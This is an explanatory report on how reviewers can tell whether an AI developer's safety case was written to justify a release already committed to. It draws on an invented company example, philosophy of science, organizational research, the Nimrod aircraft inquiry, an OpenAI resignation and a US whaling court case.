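# Detecting after-the-fact safety arguments from the order of the record

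## What does it mean for a safety argument to come after the decision?

A safety argument consists of the reasons and evidence a developer gives for holding that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. Companies that build the most capable AI models usually publish one for a new model. Most readers assume that staff tested the model and judged the remaining risk acceptable, and that the company released it because of that judgement. But a company can also decide on the release first and have its staff put together an argument to support it afterwards. This is post hoc assembly, and the resulting argument had no influence on the decision it defends. Auditors, judges, accident investigators and the people who run clinical trials all met this problem before AI developers did, and most of the methods for detecting it come from them.

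### One release and its three dates

An invented example introduces the terms. A company, Halden, has trained a general-purpose model, Heron, and plans to sell access to it. In March, a team of biologists and engineers at Halden tests whether Heron could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. By 28 March, the team has concluded that Heron adds little to what a good library offers. On 10 April, Halden signs a contract to provide Heron to a large customer by 6 May, with heavy penalties for delay. The team writes up its findings on 20 April. The chief executive approves the release on 4 May, and Heron goes on sale on 6 May.

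The chief executive's approval is the deployment decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By that definition, Heron was also deployed when Halden's own engineers started to write code with it (internal deployment), which may have been weeks before the approval.

Suppose the team organizes its write-up as an overall claim that Heron is safe enough to sell, narrower claims that support it, and the test results behind each. Engineers call such a document a safety case. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, and other dangerous industries followed. In the intended order, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer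 produces the case, a reviewer checks it, and the decision-makers receive it only after that review. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

Halden publishes a system card at launch, reporting the model's tests and safety findings. In August it publishes a risk report, which assesses the catastrophic risks of its models and the safeguards against them. Real risk reports follow their own schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months, rather than one for each release. If Anthropic decides between reports to use a model internally, it promises to discuss afterwards how it decided and whether the decision still looks reasonable. So a risk report dated after a deployment is not in itself a sign of trouble; it depends on where the reasoning for that deployment took place.

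Readers of a record like Halden's tend to treat three dates as one. The team finished its reasoning on 28 March and wrote it down on 20 April. Halden signed the contract on 10 April, after which it could no longer change its mind cheaply. That date is the commitment point, and it came more than three weeks before the formal approval.

The order that matters is whether the team reached its conclusion while Halden could still act on a different one. It did, with thirteen days to spare. The date of the write-up doesn't show this. A reviewer who compares it with the approval will conclude that the argument came first and see no problem, while one who compares it with the contract will suspect the team of writing to order. Neither comparison uses the date when the team reached its conclusion.

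A finished document used to be fair evidence of the reasoning behind it, since nobody could write a good safety case without understanding the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this inference is weakening, because companies decide under time pressure and AI tools can now generate coherent documents that no decision-maker has really understood.

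### Four situations

Moving Halden's dates around produces four different situations.

| Situation | What happened at Halden | Could bad results have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned and written first | The team concludes on 28 March and writes up on 5 April, before the contract | Yes |
| Late documentation | The team concludes on 28 March and writes up on 20 April, after the contract | Yes, while the team was reasoning |
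| Open leaning | Managers expect from February to release Heron, but wait for the March tests before they commit | Yes, if the results were bad enough |
| Post hoc assembly | Halden signs the contract, and the team then looks for reasons why Heron is safe | No |

Late documentation and post hoc assembly can leave the same evidence, a write-up dated after the contract. An open leaning is also easy to mistake for post hoc assembly, because both leave early messages in which managers talk as if the release were certain.

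*The Bottom Line*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, is the classic statement of the difference. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer, who first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign in box B's favour. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes and writes a conclusion last. The two pages may look alike, but different signs would have changed only the inquirer's conclusion, because the arguer's depended only on who paid more.

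The counterfactual test for a safety argument is whether different evidence would have changed the decision. For Halden, the test is whether the company would have delayed Heron, restricted it or added safeguards if the March results had been alarming.

People can favor a conclusion before they have decided on it. This answers most of the objection that nobody reasons like the curious inquirer. In *Against the Bottom Line*, a forum user called gRR reports always having a conclusion before looking for reasons, and doubts that anyone can argue without one. Engineers who have spent a year building a model surely hope to release it. But as one reply to gRR argues, if a person starts from a conclusion, explores the arguments and sometimes drops the conclusion, then it was never the bottom line.

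A tentative leaning still biases an argument. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a writer whose conclusion is only "pencilled in". The writer starts at 65 and ends at 55 after working through the evidence, but an unbiased analysis would give 45. For a release decision, it therefore helps to ask how bad the test results would have had to be to stop the release. If only a catastrophic result could have stopped it, the safety argument is closer to post hoc assembly than if an ambiguous result would have.

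### Why dates are only indirect evidence

Dates cannot settle the counterfactual test. Halden could have had a complete safety case on file a month before the contract, but its chief executive might never have opened it and would have signed regardless. Or the team could have done excellent work in March and written nothing until June. Good results make the problem worse, because a company that would have listened to bad news and one that would have ignored it both release the model on the same day.

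Philosophers of science have argued for two centuries over a closely related question, whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theorist already had it and made the theory fit. The philosopher John Worrall asks why the time order of theory and evidence should matter at all. In his example, creationists can account for the fossil record, but their account is defective because they had to use the fossils to construct it, not because the fossils were already known. Einstein's general relativity is the usual contrast. Astronomers already knew of the oddity in Mercury's orbit, but it counts as strong support for the theory because Einstein did not use it to build the theory.

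Dates are useful because it is hard to observe whether someone used a piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes how a theorist who knew of a result may have tailored the theory to it without noticing. An outsider has a better chance of finding out what the theorist knew and when. Similarly, nobody can rerun April with worse test results to see whether the company's contract would have changed. But a reviewer can often establish that no test results existed on 10 April, in which case they cannot have influenced the contract.

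The comparison with science is imperfect. A theorist who accommodates known facts adjusts the theory to fit them, whereas a team that assembles a safety argument after the decision keeps the conclusion fixed and selects and interprets the facts to support it. In both cases, the fit with the facts was guaranteed in advance.

### What a true conclusion does not repair

If Halden assembled its safety argument after the contract, four things went wrong, even if Heron is harmless.

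The team selected its evidence to fit the answer it knew the company needed. It had reason to choose tests that Heron would pass and to stop testing once it had enough of them. Organisational researchers call this habit decision-based evidence making, and it can mislead even if no one lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study of infant training that compared so many childhood experiences with so many later traits that some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. Anyone who picked those out afterwards and presented them as a finding would have been wrong, even though the numbers were real.

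Adverse findings also had no chance to change the conclusion. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a claim is unlikely to pass it if the claim is false. She distinguishes two meanings of "it would have passed no matter what." In the harmless sense, a class average computed from the students' scores will fit the data whatever the scores are, but it is still a good average because a wrong figure would not fit. In the damaging sense, the claim would have passed whether or not it was true. If Halden would have produced a safety argument for a dangerous Heron as readily as for a harmless one, the argument does not test whether Heron is safe.

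Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, calls arguing for safety after the decision "after-the-fact assurance" and observes that it gives the safety case no chance to influence the design, while it raises the pressure to show that the system is safe. Hawkins's main example of a bad safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met an exposed hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, traces the deeper causes to design flaws 30 years earlier in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The review found that the safety case "missed the key dangers" and that a careful one would have saved the aircraft.

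Finally, when a safety argument comes after the decision, the next argument from the same process deserves less trust. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows why. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip, since the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹ and a reliable method is a far better explanation than luck. The first person's 99 correct answers are no evidence of such a method, because that person had already seen the flips.

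If nine in ten of Halden's models are harmless and its process approves every model, the process will be right nine times in ten. Its record will look respectable, and its approval of the dangerous tenth model will read just like the others. If Halden also presents its late argument as the ground for the decision, it gains trust it has not earned. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who pretends to have predicted what she only accommodated, and suggest that the pretence offends because she claims more warrant than she has.

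### Judging the argument on its merits

Many people will reply that an argument is good or bad whatever its origin. If Heron cannot help an amateur make a pathogen, that is true no matter when Halden wrote down the reasons. John Maynard Keynes took a similar view, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". The point clearly holds in mathematics, where a valid proof is no less valid because its author set out to prove the theorem.

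A safety argument written after the decision can still be sound if all the evidence is open to checking. In a second essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence*, Yudkowsky concedes that a buyer who can look at the box can add up the signs without the arguer's help. Even an explanation for discarding evidence after the fact can be sound. During the 1919 eclipse, astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the sun bends starlight, and discarded one set of results that went against it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo regards this as legitimate because the astronomers had evidence about the mirror, though the philosopher Robert Hudson disagrees about how good that evidence was. If Halden discards an alarming result, saying the test software was broken, a reviewer with the software can check that claim, and the timing of the explanation hardly matters.

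The reply fails when the reviewer sees only what the developer selected. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. The probability that the coin favours heads, given this report, depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention.

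- If the speaker had picked those three flips before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour, or 89%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against, or 6%.
- If the speaker wants the listener to believe in heads and picks any three heads at random from those available, the odds are about 1.4 to 1 in favour, or 59%. A coin that favours tails would usually have supplied three heads as well.

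A system card that lists passed tests may leave out failed ones, so its reader needs to know how many tests the developer ran, which it left out, and when it chose the ones to publish. Access to the raw data from the published tests isn't enough, because a company already committed to its decision may have chosen never to run some tests. Reviewers also need to be able to run new tests.

Yudkowsky warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes, and a passed test is still evidence even if it is cited after the decision. A weak argument can also be evidence against the claim it defends. A commenter on gRR's post explains that if someone with every reason to find a proof looks hard and offers none, the listener should believe the claim less. Halden has full access to Heron and a great deal of money at stake, so if the best case it can make is thin,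 that counts against Heron.

### After development, before release

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make a related criticism of the whole literature on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They come from the British tradition of safety engineering, in which a safety case starts with the first design work and continues until the system goes out of use. They argue that writers on frontier AI have borrowed the method's name and prestige for something narrower, a justification written after development to explain why the finished model shows no dangerous capabilities. They compare this with aerospace, where tests such as firing birds at an engine are one step among many. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made certain decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

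Feakins and colleagues give examples of what a safety case might change if it guided development. A developer could alter the training data or the later training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons. Before anyone builds a new architecture, managers could consider whether it would make the model's written reasoning harder to read. They warn that without such steps the field may drift into "paper safety", where the document merely confirms what the company has already done.

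They criticise research papers and published sketches of safety cases, so their evidence does not show what any developer did before a particular release. They also grant that researchers in this field test models rigorously and do not set out to produce confirmatory documents, and that some of the literature, including the paper by Buhl and colleagues, discusses the earlier stages.

Their "after" differs from the one in Halden's contract. If a team writes its safety case after training but before the company commits to a release, the case comes too late to shape the model but early enough to stop the release, so it can pass the counterfactual test for the release and fail it for the design. But the two kinds of lateness are connected. By the time a model exists, the company has spent the money and often announced the product, and it can only release the model, delay it or add safeguards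 to it. A team that starts its safety argument at that stage works under the pressure Hawkins describes, even if the company has not yet formally approved the release.

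## Why do organizations gather evidence for decisions they have already made?

Managers pay for tests and reports even after their company has committed itself and no longer needs them to choose. Researchers who study organizations have explained this habit in several ways, few of which involve lying. Under most of these explanations, the habit should leave some trace in a dated record, but under one it should leave hardly any.

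### Evidence that makes, informs or supports a decision

*Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?*, by Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2010), distinguishes three ways managers use evidence. Evidence makes a decision if managers simply do what the analysis recommends. It informs a decision if they weigh it together with experience, judgement and other people's interests. It supports a decision if they have already chosen and want to justify the choice, and this third use is decision-based evidence making.

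Tingling and Brydon describe a large North American financial institution that was considering a new e-mail platform. It had reviewed the major vendors' systems twice, and both reviews recommended staying with the existing supplier. Then the head of a small but profitable and influential division pressed for a switch because the other platform worked better with a specialized tool that only this division used. Tingling and Brydon use the case to argue that managers use evidence in real decisions less often than the business press suggests. They also warn that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect, so a manager can receive tailored evidence without asking for it.

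In a dated record, this habit should appear as a question that someone asks again after getting an unwelcome answer. A third e-mail review would look suspicious if the products, prices and company's needs had not changed since the second. A new sponsor isn't proof of bad faith, though. The specialized tool was a real consideration, and a fair review could have given it some weight. The reviewer has to find out what changed between the two requests besides the person asking.

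Tingling and Brydon do not condemn the practice outright. Dave Snowden (2010), founder of the consultancy The Cynefin Company, summarized their advice in a response that summer. Managers should first ask whether formal evidence can help with the problem, and have the courage to decide on intuition if it can't. They should also check that the evidence is worth the cost of gathering it. Outside audiences may need to see evidence because it has ceremonial and signaling value, but insiders are harder to fool. Managers should therefore base decisions on objective evidence more often than not, and give manufactured evidence to insiders "rarely and sparingly".

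Snowden admired the "cynical realism" of the last two points but thought the first two were obvious, since the article did not explain how to follow them. He also objected to treating intuition as an alternative to evidence, because managers need both. He did agree with Tingling and Brydon that organizations struggle to tell when they can safely dismiss contrary evidence.

Because of that difficulty, the advice on outside audiences applies poorly to safety. Outsiders lose little if a bank makes its choice of e-mail software look better reasoned than it was. But the outside readers of a safety argument include the people who will be harmed if it is wrong, and they read it to find out whether they should worry. The advice on intuition applies better. If Halden's chief executive had written in April that the company was relying on its biologists' judgement, with few tests to back it, outsiders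 would have learned more than they could from a polished safety case in May.

If a company manufactures evidence mainly for outsiders, a reviewer can expect its internal reports to contain doubts that the public ones lack, and the public version to appear only when someone outside needs convincing. Editing for length can also remove doubts, so the reviewer should check whether the missing ones could have affected the conclusion.

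### Information as a display of competence

Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol*, described organizations that collect more information than they use and then ask for more. They observed that people often gather and interpret the information that justifies a decision after they have largely made it. They attributed this partly to incentives. The people who request information often don't pay for it, and after a failure, critics blame a manager more for lacking a relevant report than for commissioning ten useless ones. It is therefore prudent for managers to commission more reports than they expect to need.

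The rest of their explanation is that visible use of information becomes a sign of competence in a society that values rational choice. Outsiders can rarely judge a decision directly, and even its outcome may depend on luck, but they can see whether managers asked for studies and cited them. Managers who want to look competent therefore do both. They need not be insincere, because they have usually learned to value rational choice themselves.

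If this mechanism is at work, the record should contain reports that nobody discussed and requests for more tests that don't state which result would change the plan. These requests may continue after the commitment point. At Halden, a reviewer could look for a message in which a manager asks what a particular biology result means for the contract. If there are forty reports and no such message, the tests were probably for show. But unused information can have an honest purpose. Feldman and March point out that organizations also gather it to watch for surprises, much as a person reads a newspaper without a decision in mind. Managers may also have discussed the results in a meeting where no minutes were taken.

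Ann Langley's *In Search of Rationality* (1989) examined how three organizations of different types used formal analysis. She found that people commissioned it to obtain information, to communicate and persuade, to direct and control others, and for symbolic reasons, such as appearing rational or concerned. The purpose tended to vary with the positions of the people who requested, did and received the analysis. A manager who faces a choice and asks a subordinate for a study probably wants information, while a subordinate who starts a study and sends it to a superior is more likely to have settled on a proposal and to want approval.

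So a report's distribution list can be as informative as its date. If the sales department at Halden commissioned the analysis of Heron's biology tests and addressed it to the chief executive, it was probably written to persuade, even if it came weeks before the contract. Langley did not regard persuasion as a defect. She suggested that formal analysis matters more when people who don't quite trust one another share the power to decide, because they have to convince each other. An analysis written to persuade a suspicious reader may be more careful than one written for a friendly boss, if the suspicious reader could have said no.

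### When nobody can calculate the answer

Accountants met the same problem with budgets and cost figures. In *The Roles of Accounting in Organizations and Society* (1980), Burchell, Clubb and colleagues borrowed a scheme from the organization theorists James Thompson and Arthur Tuden, who sorted decisions by how unsure people are about what they want and about which actions lead to which results. Burchell and colleagues assigned accounting a different role in each combination.

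| | People know which actions lead to which results | People don't know which actions lead to which results |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what they want | Answer machine: the figures determine the choice | Learning machine: the figures help people explore the problem |
| People disagree about what they want | Ammunition machine: each side uses figures to argue for its own interest | Rationalization machine: the figures justify a choice that people made in another way |

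The bottom right cell shows why a well-meaning organization may end up with post hoc evidence. If people don't agree on the goal and can't predict the effects, no calculation can produce the decision. Somebody makes it anyway, on instinct or authority. Others then expect reasons, and the figures make the choice look as if it came from analysis.

A release like Heron's can easily fall into that cell. Biologists may disagree about whether a laboratory test with volunteers predicts what an amateur would manage at home, and managers may disagree about how much pathogen risk is acceptable in return for a useful product. An organization that demands a confident safety case under these conditions encourages rationalization.

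The two cases in the bottom row leave different traces. When departments use analysis as ammunition, the record contains rival studies that predate the decision, each favoring the department that paid for it. With rationalization, the analysis appears after the decision, and the standard it applies often does too. A reviewer should therefore look for the earliest date on which anyone at Halden wrote down how much risk would be too much. If that standard first appears in the same document as the finding that Heron met it, it may have been chosen so that Heron would pass.

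### Defending an earlier choice

The psychologist Barry Staw studied people who had already committed money and then received bad news. For his paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a financial officer at a fictional company. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while others learned that a previous officer had made that choice. Some participants then read that the chosen division had done well over the following five years, and others read that it had done badly. All of them then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

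Students who had made the first choice and then saw it fail gave the failing division an average of about $13 million. The averages in the other three conditions were between roughly $8 million and $10 million. One of those conditions included students who read the same bad results but had not made the original choice, so the results alone cannot explain the extra money. Staw attributes it to self-justification, in which people put more resources into a failing course to show themselves and others that they were right to begin it.

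Staw measured how much money people committed, but the same motive can affect the search for evidence. After an alarming result, a manager who has promised a release has reason to commission further studies that might reverse it. A dated record would then show a burst of work just after the bad news, most of it about how to continue, commissioned by the person who made the promise. A careful organization would also study an alarming result further, so the burst alone is weak evidence of this motive. Staw's design suggests a better check, which is whether colleagues who had no part in the original decision interpret the results the same way.

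### Bending evidence before the decision

J. Edward Russo and colleagues showed that the distortion starts earlier than all these accounts place it, before people have made a decision or commitment. In their experiments, which began with Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), *The Distortion of Information During Decisions*, participants choose between two options, such as two restaurants, and read about one feature at a time. After each feature, they rate which option the new information favors on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 means neither. They then say which option is ahead and how confident they are, on a scale from 50 to 100.

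The experimenters write the information to favor neither option. A control group rates the same information without making a choice, which shows how it looks to people who have no favorite. Distortion is the gap between a participant's rating and the control group's average, counted as positive if it leans toward the option the participant currently prefers. If the control group rates a paragraph at 5.0 and a participant who currently prefers restaurant A rates it at 5.6 in A's favor, the distortion is 0.6.

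The gap is reliably positive, though typically less than one point. It appears even among people who had no preference at the start, because a small early lead is enough to create one. It grows with their confidence in the leading option. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) found it among professional auditors and salespeople as well as students. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy first found out which of two options each participant would prefer on the merits, then presented the features in an order that gave the other option an early lead. Participants became more likely to choose that option, even though it was worse by their own standards.

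Small shifts in how people read evidence add up when it arrives in pieces. Suppose that in February Halden's managers think there is a 60% chance that Heron is safe, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Five test results follow, none of which would change a neutral reader's estimate. The managers hope for a release, so they read each result as 1.2 times as likely if Heron is safe as if it isn't. After all five, their odds are 1.5 × 1.2⁵, or about 3.7 to 1, and they are 79% sure.

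In this example, the documents are in the right order, with the tests first, then the interpretation, then the contract, and the managers sincerely believe that they followed the evidence. This is the open leaning case from the earlier table of four situations. Russo's results show that the order of the documents can rule out a decision made before the evidence existed, but cannot show that anyone weighed the evidence fairly.

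Predecisional distortion therefore leaves very little for a reviewer to find in the dates. The best evidence of it is unequal treatment of results. If the team reran every alarming test but accepted every reassuring one the first time, the pattern will appear in the rerun logs, even though each rerun may have had a good reason. A reviewer can also give the raw results to specialists who don't know the company's interpretation or conclusion, then compare their reading with the company's. Companies can reduce the problem by setting pass marks before testing, because the interpretation is then already settled.

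### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a complete safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is probably the most detailed public study of how an organization produced evidence for a conclusion it already held.

XV230, the Nimrod that burned, entered service in October 1969, but safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft only in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case began in April 2001, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team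 produced the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

Nearly everyone involved in the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The Review concluded that this belief fatally undermined the work and turned it into a paperwork exercise. People who assume an aircraft is safe don't look hard for reasons it might not be, and their failure to find any seems to confirm the assumption. Haddon-Cave later called such safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies and said they tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants.

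BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards it had listed "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It left Hazard H73, the fire risk from a hot-air pipe close to the fuel system, both open and unclassified. This was the hazard that destroyed XV230. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and the Review found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then dealt with the outstanding risks itself and rated H73 as "Tolerable".

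In a 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely to the manufacturer. This shorter account omits the project team's part in the failure, including the rating of H73, so a reviewer who relied on it would blame the wrong organization for that rating.

The inquiry could establish much of this by comparing documents with each other and with the aircraft. Chapter 5 of the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the British regulator's guide, lists some of the contradictions:

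- The writers claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the area where the fire later started. That area had neither.
- They assumed that the hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines were starting, although crews routinely used it throughout a flight.
- They treated insulation as protection against the pipe's heat, but the insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition elsewhere.
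- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. The Review counted 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006.

Any of the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft could have corrected the second item. According to Haddon-Cave, none of the operators or engineers at the Nimrod's base helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The Military Aviation Authority says that only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it.

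In November 2004, after BAE Systems had begun handing over its work but four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review said that this "should have been a 'wake up call'". The rupture was new evidence about H73, the hazard that the writers had left open, and they still had time to use it. Writers who were following the evidence would have gone back to that hazard, but the conclusion stayed the same.

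The sequence of steps in the Nimrod record looked respectable on paper. A contractor had identified the hazards, an independent adviser had attended the meetings, and the responsible team had signed. An auditor who checked only that these steps happened in the right order would have found nothing wrong. Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases usually stop there, and quoted a former railway inspector's evidence to an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. The same warning applies to a reviewer of AI safety arguments who looks only at dates. The Nimrod dates become informative when compared with what each person had read by then and how many hazards were still open.

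The phrase "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues use for frontier AI, comes from Haddon-Cave's inquiry. Paper safety can come from the format of a safety case as well as from the writer's attitude. Many engineers set out safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims and evidence below. Haddon-Cave warned that the top goal in such a diagram is to prove that the system is safe, so the writer must take care that "logic drives the answer, not vice-versa". The notation always puts the conclusion at the top, so its position there is not evidence that the writer started from it.

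A safety case written for the Nimrod in 2001 could not have preceded the decision to fly an aircraft already in service for three decades, so lateness alone did not make it a bad safety case. Haddon-Cave agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that reconstructing the case the designers should have written at the start is counterproductive. They thought that writers of late safety cases should look for hazards and identify where controls are inadequate and repairs necessary. The Review therefore proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. A late argument of this kind can still lead to changes, such as grounding the aircraft or rerouting a pipe.

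Kelly called the opposite type the "apologetic safety case". In the Military Aviation Authority's summary, an honest analysis after the design is final may leave a choice between an expensive redesign, limits on how people use the system, and a document stitched together from whatever evidence is available. A typical sentence in an apologetic safety case is "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". A reviewer can search for such sentences and ask, for each, whether anyone considered changing X.

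The Nimrod record contains both honest error and concealment. Many people sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe, yet the Review also found that BAE Systems had withheld the number of open hazards from its customer. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it had learned from the mistakes in what it called the 2001 safety review, had already applied the lessons, and deeply regretted the loss of life. Honest error and concealment can occur together because people who are sure that a system is safe may see little harm in hiding that the paperwork isn't finished.

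### A resignation at OpenAI

AI developers rarely publish the internal records that an investigation like Haddon-Cave's would need, so former employees are an important source. On 3 October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, announced his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, and his reports covered 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

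Robinson objected to OpenAI's pace and culture. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him praising his former colleagues, who "work hard, and try to make good choices", but saying that the company takes too little care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also called the company's culture "broken" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

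Robinson mainly criticized the policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases systems, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

In the passages these outlets quote, Robinson does not say that OpenAI wrote its safety reports to justify launches it had already decided on. A sprint between launches would make that more likely, since a fixed launch date puts pressure on whoever writes the report. But a rushed report can also be honest but incomplete, and his description of colleagues who try to make good choices fits that explanation at least as well.

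Iterative deployment also differs from post hoc assembly, although both produce evidence after a release. A company that releases a system to learn from it admits that some of the evidence will come later, and it can act on what it finds. Snowden, of the Cynefin Company, defends something similar for complex problems, where the known facts support several courses of action. He would allow a step whose failure does little damage, if the organization can monitor the effects and has sketched out in advance how to limit a bad result. Robinson objects that failures at OpenAI are becoming too large for that reasoning. A reviewer can usefully ask whether the company wrote down before the launch what it would watch for and what would make it withdraw the model.

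Constantin reports that OpenAI replied through a spokesperson, who told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. These statements concern current and future measures and do not address how OpenAI made its earlier launch decisions.

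The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favor is that it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week, after the model failed the company's safety tests. The counterfactual test checks whether bad results could have stopped a release, and at least once they did. But one shelved launch doesn't show how bad the results would have had to be to stop any of the 12 launches that Robinson's reports covered.

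## Which came first, the evidence or the commitment?

To learn whether a safety argument could have influenced a release, a reviewer can find the date the company committed to the release and check which evidence existed by then. Courts and auditors have made this comparison for decades. It requires judgment because people disagree about which act counts as the commitment.

### Building the timeline

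The method takes five steps.

1. List every act that made it costlier to delay, restrict or cancel the release, such as signing a contract, announcing a launch date, giving outside partners access or letting staff use the model.
2. Date each act and write down what reversing it would have cost, and who would have paid.
3. Date each piece of evidence by when its result reached someone who could stop the release. The test itself will be earlier, and the report on it often later.
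4. Date each sign-off and list what the signatory had received by then.
5. Choose the commitment point and mark every piece of evidence that arrived after it.

Suppose a second team at Halden, the invented company with the model Heron, also tested whether Heron could help criminals break into computers, and finished on 22 April.

| Date | Entry in the record | Relative to the contract |
|---|---|---|
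| 28 March | The first team concludes that Heron adds little to what an amateur could learn about pathogens from a library | Before |
| 10 April | Halden signs the contract, with heavy penalties for delay | Commitment point |
| 20 April | The first team writes up its conclusion | After, but the reasoning came before |
| 22 April | The second team finishes its hacking tests | After |
| 4 May | The chief executive approves the release | After |

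A single verdict on Halden's whole safety argument would be wrong about half of it, because bad results on pathogens could have stopped the contract but bad results on hacking could not. If the hacking results had been bad, Halden could still have added safeguards or paid the penalty.

How far the contract committed Halden also depends mainly on the size of the penalty for delaying after a failed safety test. If there had been no penalty, signing would hardly have committed the company to anything, but if the penalty would have bankrupted Halden, the approval on 4 May was a formality.

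Choosing the commitment point involves judgement, so reviewers should do it before they look at the dates of the evidence. A reviewer who already knows that the hacking results arrived on 22 April can clear Halden by picking 4 May, or condemn it by picking the first day its engineers used Heron.

### A promise to support a whale hunt

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit compared the date of a commitment with the date of the study that should have informed it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions they propose. An agency may start with a short study, the environmental assessment. If it finds that the effects will be significant, it must write a much fuller impact statement; otherwise, it can go ahead.

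The Makah, a tribe in Washington State, have a treaty right to hunt whales but stopped in the 1920s, when commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1995, after the species had recovered, they asked the US government to help them get a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In January 1996, an official at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) emailed colleagues that the agencies had agreed to support a quota of five whales. On 22 March, NOAA signed an agreement to propose the quota once the tribe had written a statement of need. The United States proposed the quota that June but withdrew the proposal for lack of votes.

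Nobody had yet assessed the environmental effects. NOAA agreed to do so only in July 1997, after a lawyer for two of the hunt's opponents complained. It circulated a draft assessment in August, signed a second agreement with the tribe on 13 October, and issued the final assessment four days later, finding no significant impact. The Commission met the next day and approved a quota.

Under the court's test, an agency must prepare its study before "any irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources". Two of the three judges found that NOAA had made that commitment in its March 1996 agreement, more than a year before the assessment. As in the counterfactual test at the start of this report, they asked what would have happened if the assessment had reached the opposite conclusion. NOAA would have had to write a full impact statement and might have been unable to keep its promise, and so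 breached its contract. The judges also observed that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the result but did not.

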